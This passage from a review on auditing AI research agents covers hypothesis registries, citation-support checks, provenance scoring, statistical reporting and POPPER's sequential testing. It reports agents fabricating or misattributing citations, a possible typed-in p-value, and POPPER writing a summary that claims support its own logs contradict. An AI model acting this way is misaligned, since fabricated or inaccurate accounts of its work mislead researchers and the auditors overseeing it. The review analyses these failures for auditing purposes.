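The records described so far are general-purpose, but the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) records the history of each hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) present it in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. HEP was partly motivated by *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which analysed how agents reasoned in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the logs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The three models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so current models may do better.

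HEP consists of a *registry* that stores the hypotheses and seven tools that the agent uses to read and change it. Each hypothesis has an identifier, a plain-language statement, an observation that it predicts, its parent hypotheses, a current state, and a *belief* $P(H)$, which is the probability that the agent currently assigns to the hypothesis being true. The registry is an append-only, hash-chained log, and the software computes the current state of a hypothesis by replaying its events.

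A hypothesis can arise in four ways:

- **De novo:** the agent proposes it from scratch.
- **Inspired by:** the agent credits an earlier hypothesis, but the new one doesn't count as its descendant.
- **Refine:** the agent creates a modified child, and the parent stays in the registry with its own state.
- **Merge:** the agent combines several hypotheses about the same question, and any that are still unresolved become dormant.

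The agent can refine or merge only hypotheses that already have a verdict or some evidence. Refining a hypothesis creates a child and leaves the original wording intact, much as in PROV.

Each hypothesis is in one of five states: proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. A dormant hypothesis is one the agent has shelved, with a reason. The registry accepts "supported" only if the belief is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can change a belief only by attaching evidence, which it must label by kind (such as simulation or literature) and by direction.

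In one example, the agent proposed a hypothesis with a belief of 0.35. It then attached a piece of evidence, lowered the belief to 0.16 and marked the hypothesis "refuted". The log records each step, along with the agent's written reason for the new belief.

What the reader can't find is a calculation. In the words of Takahara and Mizoguchi, beliefs are "elicited rather than computed", which means that the agent simply states them. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

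$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{1-P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A fall from 0.35 to 0.16 in the hypothesis's probability takes the odds from 0.54 to 0.19, a factor of about 0.35, so the evidence would have to be about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis were false as if it were true. HEP doesn't require the agent to report that figure, so nobody can check it against the data.

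The verdict also depends on the starting belief. If the belief had started at 0.5, the same evidence would have lowered it only to 0.26, and the registry would have rejected the verdict "refuted". King proposes that an AI scientist should store the prior probabilities, what each hypothesis predicted, the observed data, the resulting probabilities, and how far the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. An auditor could then redo the calculation, though they might still dispute the inputs.

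HEP also relies on the agent to judge the quality of its evidence. A computational or analytical result can change a belief only if the agent certifies that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise, the registry keeps the result but marks it insufficient. This is a weak check because the same agent runs the test, certifies the result and chooses the new belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditing agent.

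### How HEP performed

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP on three questions in materials science. Each question was about which crystal structure a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. The families were dioxides, double perovskites (oxides that contain several metals), and compounds of a transition metal with one other element. The agent could calculate the favored structure for any one compound, but it had to work out the general rule by forming and testing hypotheses.

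With GPT-5.5, the agent produced between 10 and 20 hypotheses per question and left none unresolved. Each time, it ended with a general rule to which it assigned a belief of at least 0.90, after checking the rule's predictions on compounds it had not yet examined. Some beliefs changed considerably. Its belief in one hypothesis about the double perovskites rose from 0.45 to 0.83, while its belief in a textbook-style explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The general rules describe the force model's behaviour, and nobody has checked whether they hold for real materials.

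On the dioxide question, Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared HEP with an agent that plans, acts and replans, using the same language model and three runs per condition. They sorted every step into categories such as test, evidence and belief update. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. With HEP, a belief update immediately followed evidence 78% of the time.

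That contrast is weaker than it looks, because HEP's own tools produce the belief updates being counted. Whenever the HEP agent attached evidence and changed a belief in a single tool call, the researchers counted that call as both an evidence step and a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so it could score only by discussing its beliefs in free text, which GPT-5.5 then classified. It may have revised a belief without writing down a probability. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers had also asked the planning agent to state its beliefs, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that such prompting might draw out belief updates. The comparison also doesn't show whether HEP led to better answers.

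It does show that GPT-5.5 used the tools as intended, which weaker models often failed to do. The table gives averages over three runs on the dioxide question. "Generations" is the length of the longest line of descent from an original hypothesis.

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Generations | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | None in two runs, all in the third |

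In its third run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. A registry that requires evidence before a belief changes still can't make a model record that evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose software designs, and neither had anything like HEP's registry.

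The most worrying result is that, across all three questions, every hypothesis that started with a belief above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high beliefs only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

The data fit both readings. Refined and merged hypotheses started with average beliefs of 0.70 and 0.81, compared with 0.35 for de novo ones. They built on hypotheses that already had evidence or a verdict, so some of that confidence was probably reasonable. But 0.81 is already above the threshold for "supported", so the threshold does little to make the agent test a typical merged hypothesis further. The same evidence could also count twice, first for the parents and then in the child's starting belief. To separate the two readings, someone else could design tests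 for the hypotheses above 0.7, without seeing the agent's beliefs, and count how many survive.

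## Checking whether the cited sources support the claim

In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent can attach a paper to a hypothesis and label the paper as evidence for or against it. The registry stores the label without comparing it with the paper, so an auditor has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

### Five checks on a citation

Suppose a system writes "switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release in human T cells" and cites a paper. An auditor can ask five questions, in this order:

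1. Does the paper exist?
2. Did the system have the paper when it wrote the claim?
3. Does a passage in the paper report that interleukin-2 release fell?
4. Did the experiment use human T cells and switch off ZAP70 itself?
5. Does the report also show any papers that found no drop?

A program can check that a cited paper exists by looking up its identifier, as in the Cell Painting study described in the section on evidence gates. Agents with search tools now rarely fail this check. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical questions and access to databases such as PubMed, and 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations did not lead to a real paper. When a lookup fails, it is harder to tell whether the paper was invented or is real but has a faulty reference. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a language model reviewed the results of a stricter automatic checker.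 It identified 57 of 73 fabricated citations, but about one in five of those it called fabricated were real.

To check whether the system had access to a source, the auditor needs the log of what it retrieved, because a model can name a real paper from memory without having read it. A system also sometimes has good evidence but cites something else. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the attached citation accounted for the largest share of supported claims, 30–46%. Other claims were supported by a different page the answer cited, or by a page the agent retrieved but never cited.

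A citation can pass both of these checks and still fail to support the claim. One agent in Jeong's audit wrote that a vaccine kept about 91% efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct, and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed identifier it cited belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

Finding the relevant passage takes longer when a citation points to a whole paper, as many do. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% used citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and 12% to sentences.

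The cited passage may also describe a different experiment from the one in the claim. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry system that planned correct syntheses but cited papers on reactions with different catalysts or starting materials. These citations look convincing because only one or two conditions differ.

A model can lose contrary evidence while writing, even if the search found it. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), language models rewrote sentences that cite other work. In a sample that people also labelled, one language model acting as judge classified 35% of the original citations as contrasting with the cited work, compared with 19% of the rewritten ones. Supporting citations rose from 34% to 56%. The human labels shifted in the same direction.

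### Why a search returns both sides

Many systems search by turning the query and each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes from the text. The software then compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, as they tend to when the texts share a topic. Reports of a trial in which a treatment worked and one in which it didn't may differ only in a few words, such as "no significant", so both score highly against the same claim.

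Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas support often isn't. A finding about all human T cells supports a claim about one type of T cell, but a finding about one type doesn't establish the claim about all of them. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is mathematically incapable of representing entailment or contradiction. They are right about entailment, which has a direction, but the conclusion is too strong for contradiction, which is symmetric. Developers could train embeddings that move contradictory statements apart, although ordinary search tools mostly give high scores to texts that share a topic.

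Matching words has the same problem. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured the overlap in vocabulary between scientific claims and passages that people had labelled as supporting or refuting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. A model that read each claim together with its passage separated the two groups much more clearly, with average support scores of 0.83 and 0.50.

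Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, found something similar in chains of medical papers where each paper cites the one before. Neighbouring papers had an average embedding similarity of 0.988 in chains with a sound line of reasoning and 0.987 in chains without one. But almost all the similarities were close to 0.99, so the embedding may have been poor at separating medical papers of any kind.

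### How a model judges support, and how often it errs

A passage *entails* a claim if someone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. In practice, software uses a looser test, in which a model takes the claim and the passage together and outputs a label or a score between 0 and 1.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms", with a citation to a calculus textbook. The judge first decides whether the source is relevant, and the book passes because it covers Taylor series. Using a separate prompt, the judge then checks whether the facts, numbers and dates in the claim appear in the source and whether anything there contradicts them. The citation fails because the book defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum. It would also fail if the book didn't mention the point,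 so an auditor who sees only the score can't tell whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges against human-reviewed labels on 624 claim–citation pairs from a report with many deliberate errors. The judges caught about 86% of even the subtlest errors, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but more expensive judges weren't reliably better.

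Suppose 90 of a report's 100 citations are good. At those rates, a judge would flag nine or ten of the bad citations and 16 to 42 of the good ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. Ordinary reports may be easier to judge than this one, which its makers designed to be difficult.

Goo and colleagues compared five judges on 208 claim–passage pairs with human labels:

| Judge | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs rejected |
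|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

When these judges scored the same answers from research agents, the rate of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the judges give continuous scores, and they separated good citations from bad about equally well, so they differ mainly in their thresholds. They also flagged different citations, and another judge accepted 60–80% of the citations that any one of them flagged. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless it is reported with the judge and its threshold.

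Some studies found closer agreement with people than Leung and colleagues did. On factual support, Leung's judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.70, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for a model that classified citation failures, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports about 0.82 for Chinese legal reports. The deliberate errors in Leung's test probably explain part of the difference.

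Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from human labels. Their method takes $n$ citations that people have judged unsupported and sorts them by the judge's score, from lowest to highest. It then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the one in position $k$, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations that the auditor is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and $\alpha$ at 10%, $k$ is 90, and the rule catches at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, provided that the new ones resemble the labelled ones. This condition matters a great deal. When the team set the threshold with easy examples (unrelated passages from the same paper), the rule caught only 37% of the harder unsupported citations in another dataset.

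### Measured support in practice

Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, published in September, gave eight models 17 hypotheses such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". Four clinicians had judged 11 of them to be supported. Each model had to say whether the literature supported the hypothesis and, if so, provide three papers with links, abstracts and exact quotations. The totals across all eight models are poor:

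| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers cited | 369 |
| Papers that exist | 103 |
| Papers that support the hypothesis | 67 |
| Correct links | 55 |
| Exact quotations that support the claim | 9 |

Of the 36 real papers that didn't support the hypothesis, seven reported only an association. The models also rarely rejected a hypothesis. Five of them reached the right conclusion 12 times out of 17, one more than they would have by always answering yes.

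These figures are a poor guide to current research agents. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five had retrieved no documents for the task, according to the models' own answers. Such answers are unreliable, but a lack of retrieval would explain why so many of the cited papers didn't exist. Jeong's agents had search tools and almost never cited a nonexistent paper. However, 15.9% of the papers they cited were the wrong paper for the claim according to one model judge, and 10.6% according to a judge from another model family.

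Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a larger problem in general web research. They tested 14 models, now superseded, as research agents. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were on topic, but the sources supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Support fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team suggests that models mix up facts when combining many sources, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

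The measurement method may account for part of the shortfall. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it, perhaps including some that the source wasn't meant to cover. A model also judged the support, and Leung and colleagues, who built on the same method, found that such judges reject many good citations. The fall with more searching is harder to explain this way, because the method stayed the same. All these audits check citations to papers and web pages, while the Chain-of-Evidence audits in a later section examine the records of a finished study.

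One response is to train a model to follow the evidence more closely. HypER, a small model, learned to recognise whether each paper in a chain builds on the one before, and where the chain breaks. It became much better at this, but its hypotheses improved less. On sound chains, an automatic score for how well the explanation matched the papers rose from 0.305 to 0.327. With about 30 chains per model and a spread of 0.12 to 0.14, that difference could easily be chance.

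The score rose more, from 0.303 to 0.364, on chains where the researchers had swapped in unrelated papers. But it measures agreement with the whole chain, including the unrelated papers, so a higher score isn't clearly better. Vasu and colleagues also asked medical experts to rate 15 outputs. The ratings averaged 3.47 out of 5 for whether the explanation followed from the model's analysis of the papers, and 4.22 for feasibility.

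### Scoring a whole report

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, which scores how well a complete report connects its claims to evidence. The system has to build a graph with three kinds of node:

- A source node holds an identifier, a link, an excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- A reasoning node holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it.
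- A claim node holds a statement and its position in the report.

Each arrow between nodes is labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" arrow also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly one node entails the other. A reader audits a claim by following the arrows back to its sources.

Provenance coverage is the fraction of claims $C$ for which this path, $\pi(c)$, is complete:

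$$PCov=\frac{|\{c\in C:\pi(c)\text{ is complete}\}|}{|C|}$$

Provenance soundness looks at the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all pairs in which a claim $c$ cites a source $s$. It is the fraction whose entailment score $v(c,s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$PSnd=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(c,s)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{1}[v(c,s)>\tau]$$

Contradiction transparency divides the conflicts that the system reports, $\mathcal{D}$, by all the conflicts among its sources, $\mathcal{K}$:

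$$CTran=\frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}$$

The fourth score is audit effort, measured in minutes of expert time per claim. To save expert time, a program could instead count the steps and sources on each claim's path.

The paper illustrates the scores with the question of whether retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives retrieved documents before it answers, makes long answers more accurate. A system finds four sources and makes three claims: retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and the improvement holds across model sizes and subjects. In the version without a graph, only the accuracy claim has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3. One of four citation pairs scores above the threshold of 0.5, so soundness is 1/4. The system reports none of the conflicts, so transparency is 0. The version with a graph scores 1.0 on all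 three.

The paper describes the soundness score in two ways. The diagram's caption gives one valid citation pair out of four, which fits the formula. The main text says that one of four claim nodes has a complete path, but there are only three claims, and coverage, a separate score, measures complete paths. The caption's two conflicts are each between a source and a claim, whereas the transparency formula counts conflicts between sources. The scores illustrate a proposal and don't come from measuring a working system.

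Transparency is undefined (0/0) when the retrieved sources all agree. Soundness has a more serious problem. It requires each source to entail the claim by itself, and the sources for a new hypothesis usually won't. For example, no single paper entailed Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. An auditor would do better to check each source against the premise it supports, then judge the step from the premises to the hypothesis. The graph has reasoning nodes for that step, but the soundness formula doesn't score them.

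### Would larger models or plain logs be enough?

Rasheed and colleagues disagree with people who expect larger models to make such graphs unnecessary. They argue that writing correct text and attributing it correctly are different abilities, and that a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even if the claim is correct. The second argument holds however good models become. The evidence for the first is mixed. Search tools nearly eliminated invented papers in Jeong's setting, but in Onweller and colleagues' tests Claude Opus 4.5 had 77% factual support and the newer Opus 4.6 had 54%. Future models may well do better, but finding out would require an audit.

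Timestamped logs record actions but not how a source supports a claim, which is why evaluators of The AI Scientist spent hours reconstructing one of its mistakes. A graph would shorten that search by pointing to the relevant passage, though others argue that logs are sufficient and much easier to collect. The graph wouldn't necessarily show why the system made its choice, because its reasoning nodes would hold only the model's stated reasons.

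Before an automated check can follow the links in a graph, a person or program has to extract the claims and judge those links. PaperTrail, a research interface that does this while the user waits, took about 90 seconds per question. Rasheed and colleagues say that automated graph checks run in milliseconds per claim, which may be true once the graph is finished.

### What readers do with the links

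PaperTrail splits both the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. It shows the reader which claims in the answer lack support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested the extraction step on 50 passages from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Extracted claims that matched a reference claim | Reference claims that the system found |
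|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | 69% | 62% |
| BioClaimDetect | 63% | 88% |

The figures for matching extracted claims are probably too low, since PaperTrail splits sentences more finely than the reference lists do. But the test counted two claims as a match if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so it might have accepted a claim that reversed the original meaning.

The team then asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two texts written by a language model, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that only linked sentences to source passages. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface, a statistically significant difference. The participants still kept about the same share of the model's text, 75% with PaperTrail and 73% without it. They rated PaperTrail less usable, at 4.48 against 5.05.

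Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface left less time for editing, since the instructions recommended about 20 minutes per task. Doubting a text may also be easier than rewriting it. The editing measure counted changed words without checking whether the changes corrected mistakes, so participants could have fixed more errors with PaperTrail without changing more words.

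## Attaching statistics that measure support

When a claim cites a paper, an auditor can read the paper, but when the system ran the analysis itself, the evidence consists of numbers, and one number is rarely enough to judge the claim. Suppose a report states that switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release "significantly (p = 0.03)". The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if ZAP70 had no effect. A reader can't tell from it how large the drop was, how many donors gave cells, or how many other analyses the system ran first.

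### The numbers a claim should carry

Here is a fuller set for the ZAP70 claim, with invented values:

| Number | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 12 donors | How much data there was |
| Effect size and interval | 40% drop, 25% to 55% | Whether the effect is big enough to matter |
| Test | Paired t-test | What the p-value assumes |
| p-value | 0.0001 | How surprising the result is if there is no effect |
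| Analyses tried | 3, all listed | How many chances there were for a fluke |

An auditor can check some of these numbers against one another. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, describe a system that tests hypotheses about medical scans. Language-model agents plan the analysis, another program outlines organs or tumours in the images, and the agents write and run the statistical code. In one example, VERITAS compared 30 patients who had dilated cardiomyopathy (an enlarged, weak heart) with 30 healthy people. The left ventricle pumped out 18.6% of its blood per beat in the patients and 61.2% in the healthy group, with standard deviations of 8.2 and 5.3 points. The standard error of the difference should therefore be

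$$\sqrt{\frac{8.2^2}{30}+\frac{5.3^2}{30}}\approx 1.78$$

Dividing the difference of −42.6 points by its standard error of 1.78 gives a t-statistic of −23.9, close to the reported −23.83. A large mismatch would mean that at least one of the numbers was wrong. This check can't detect bad measurements, though. VERITAS treats each outline of the heart as exact, so the reported interval of 39.1 to 46.1 points doesn't allow for errors in the outlines.

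For a full audit, a reviewer follows the saved files from the plan to the outlines, the code, the results and the final wording. During the run, software also rejects incomplete results, invalid sample sizes, code that makes up data, and plans that need data the dataset lacks.

Stoffl and colleagues ran 64 hypotheses ten times each and counted how many runs reported the test, sample sizes, effect size and p-value. With GPT-5.2, 86.6% did, compared with 77.3% for smaller models that a hospital could run itself. A run gets credit for reporting the numbers even if they are wrong. A separate scan of the code flagged 15.0% of the GPT-5.2 analyses for a "literal p", which the paper describes inconsistently, once as a typed-in p-value and once as a typed-in significance threshold. Typing in a threshold is normal practice, but typing in a p-value is fabrication, so it's hard to know how worrying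 the 15.0% is.

A statistic is hard to interpret unless the test is named. When the team repeated the heart analysis 100 times with the smaller models, the median effect size was −6.15, but in about a quarter of successful runs the effect size was −1.00 or weaker. The middle half of the p-values ranged from about $10^{-29}$ to $10^{-11}$. Some runs probably used a rank test, which gives a p-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$ and a rank-based effect size of exactly −1 when two groups of 30 don't overlap at all. Both analyses would then agree, but a reader who saw only the numbers might think they conflicted.

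A non-significant result needs one more number. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. VERITAS calculates power for the smallest effect that would matter, and a fixed rule then assigns one of four labels:

- **Supported:** p is below 0.05 and the effect has the predicted direction.
- **Refuted:** p is below 0.05 and the effect has the opposite direction, or p is at least 0.05 and power is at least 80%.
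- **Underpowered:** p is at least 0.05 and power is below 80%.
- **Invalid:** the data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed.

The test of one brain tumour hypothesis compared 13 patients with 86, which gave it a power of only 38%. The result was not significant, and labelling it "underpowered" keeps it from being mistaken for a refutation.

The rule for "refuted" is still too lenient. One time in five, a test with 80% power misses an effect of the smallest size that matters, and the rule then calls a true hypothesis refuted. The interval around a non-significant estimate can extend to 1.4 times that smallest effect. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the smallest effect that matters, as the rewritten ZAP70 claim does, would be safer. The choice of that effect can also decide the label. For the 60 people in the heart study, power was 48% for a standardised effect of 0.5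 and 86% for one of 0.8, so a non-significant result would have been labelled "underpowered" with the smaller effect and "refuted" with the larger one.

Asking for the statistics also reveals lucky answers. On the five hypotheses that required models with several variables, simpler systems gave the right yes-or-no answer up to 92% of the time but never produced statistics that earned the right label. All five hypotheses were true, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the yes-or-no answers. VERITAS with GPT-5.2 earned the right label in 16% of its runs on these hypotheses.

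### Many hypotheses and many attempts

Even correct statistics mislead when a system tests many hypotheses and reports only those that pass. Suppose it tests 200, of which 20 are true, with 80% power and a 5% error rate. On average, 16 of the 20 true hypotheses pass, and so do 9 of the 180 false ones. That makes 25 passes, of which 36% are false. The share depends heavily on how many of the original hypotheses were true:

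| True hypotheses out of 200 | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 86% |

Nobody knows in advance which row applies to a new hypothesis-writing system. Each claim should therefore include the number of hypotheses in its batch, so that readers can correct for it. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This nearly eliminates false passes, but in a typical test the power would drop from 80% to about 20%, so only about 4 of the 20 true hypotheses would pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of passes that are false, by letting the threshold rise with the number of small p-values.

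Repeated attempts at one hypothesis also produce flukes, which is why the provenance record should include the failed ones. If there is no effect and a system runs $m$ independent analyses, the probability that the smallest p-value is $p$ or lower is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If there is no real effect, the chance of getting a p-value of 0.03 or lower at least once is 3% after one attempt, 14% after five independent attempts and 46% after twenty, so a reader can't interpret a reported p-value of 0.03 without knowing how many attempts were made. Attempts on the same data are usually correlated, which tends to make the true chance lower, but calculating it requires a record of what the attempts were.

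Stoffl and colleagues found that, on the brain tumour data, VERITAS with GPT-5.2 executed code an average of 6.4 times per statistical analysis, and up to 17 times. Some changes between runs were harmless, such as adding plots, but the agents also changed how they encoded variables, which can change the p-value. The four numbers that the team requires don't include a count of attempts, so an auditor has to get it from the execution logs.

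Results can vary a lot between runs of the same analysis. The team also repeated an analysis of whether a chemical change to the MGMT gene is associated with longer survival in patients with aggressive brain tumours. Of 100 runs with the smaller models, 68 finished, and the middle half of their p-values ranged from 0.034 to 0.70. Someone who kept only the best run could report a significant result, while someone who ran the analysis only once might have found no significant association.

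### How POPPER combines tests

A language model rarely knows in advance how many tests it will need. Huang and colleagues designed POPPER so that it can keep testing and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the error rate. It works as follows:

1. A design agent works out something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, such as a correlation between ZAP70 and genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. It states the corresponding *null hypothesis*, that there is no correlation.
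2. A second model scores the test's relevance, and the software discards tests with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code that produces a p-value.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

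An *e-value* is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a fair bet of 1 against the null hypothesis: if the null is true, the bettor can't expect to gain, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. POPPER calculates the e-value as

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

If the null is true, a well-behaved p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average payout is

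$$\int_0^1 \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}\,dp=1$$

Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If each bet is fair given the earlier results, the product also averages at most 1, no matter when the bettor stops. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the threshold is 10 when $\alpha$ is 10%.

With $\kappa=0.5$, the formula becomes $e=0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and any larger value reduces it. The freedom to continue testing requires stronger evidence from a single test, which needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the threshold of 10, whereas an ordinary test at the same error rate needs only 0.1.

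This is POPPER's published run for "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", with the individual e-values added:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway? | None | 0.5 | Not given |
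| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. The final product is 30.78 (allowing for rounding) only if the software counted that test as p = 1, which halves the product. Skipping the test would have given about 61.5. Huang and colleagues write that the software records a failed attempt and moves on, which suggests that it skips the test. But their log for another gene, LCP2, confirms that the software counts such a test as p = 1. The agent couldn't run a test and returned "P-value = 1.00e+00 (default when test cannot be performed)", and the software assigned a factor of 0.5. Counting the test as p = 1 is more cautious than skipping it, but a factor of two can decide whether a hypothesis passes, so the rule should be explicit.

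### What POPPER's guarantee rests on

The error guarantee requires three assumptions:

- **Implication:** if the main null hypothesis is true, so is the null hypothesis of every test. If ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2, for example, the two genes' activity must not correlate.
- **Sequential information:** each e-value is fair given the data that earlier tests used, and the models' training was independent of the data.
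- **Optional stopping:** the decision to stop depends only on the data so far.

The program satisfies the stopping assumption by applying a fixed threshold. The implication assumption depends almost entirely on the models' judgement. The sequential information assumption depends partly on their judgement too, because a model chooses the data and writes the code for each p-value. It's also hard to guarantee that the models' training was independent of public datasets that many papers discuss.

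The LCP2 run shows how the implication assumption can fail. After three tests, the product was 0.41. The fourth test found that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than in others, which raised the product to 22.68, and POPPER declared the hypothesis validated. But a gene can be active in immune tissue for many reasons unrelated to interleukin-2. POPPER's design agent rejected the same test for this reason in a run on another gene, RAB39A, but it accepted the test for LCP2, and the relevance checker scored it 0.8 out of 1. The checker's instructions cover evidence strength, mechanism and predictive value, and a test can do well on all of these without satisfying the implication assumption.

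POPPER's written summary of the LCP2 run is also wrong. It reports a "strong correlation" between LCP2 and interleukin-2 and "significant physical interactions", although both tests have a p-value of 1 in the log. Huang and colleagues present this run as a success because the conclusion matches their reference answer. An auditor who read only the summary would think three tests supported the claim, when one invalid test had supplied nearly all the evidence.

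In a run for the gene GRAP2, the problem is that the later tests added little new information. All four tests used the same table of gene activity across tissues, and all were variations on checking whether GRAP2 and interleukin-2 rise and fall together. The p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and the product of the e-values was 20.9. But once one test had found a correlation of about 0.35 in that table, the others were likely to find it again. The strongest test alone gives an e-value of only 3.0, far below the threshold. A simple program could prevent the same data from being counted twice.

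### How POPPER performed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and permitted an error rate of 10%. They shuffled the columns of each dataset to create false hypotheses and measured power on hypotheses that earlier research supported.

| Benchmark | False hypotheses validated | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench, six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% |
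| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

POPPER's error rates are close to or below the target. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, validated between 17% and 31% of the false hypotheses. Removing the relevance checker raised POPPER's error rate to 34% for interleukin-2 and 30% for interferon-gamma. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The formula was the same, so the guarantee fails if the model designs bad tests.

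Shuffling may also make the false hypotheses too easy to reject, because it breaks many real associations, probably including misleading ones such as a gene's activity in immune tissue. A plausible but false hypothesis about real data could be much harder to reject.

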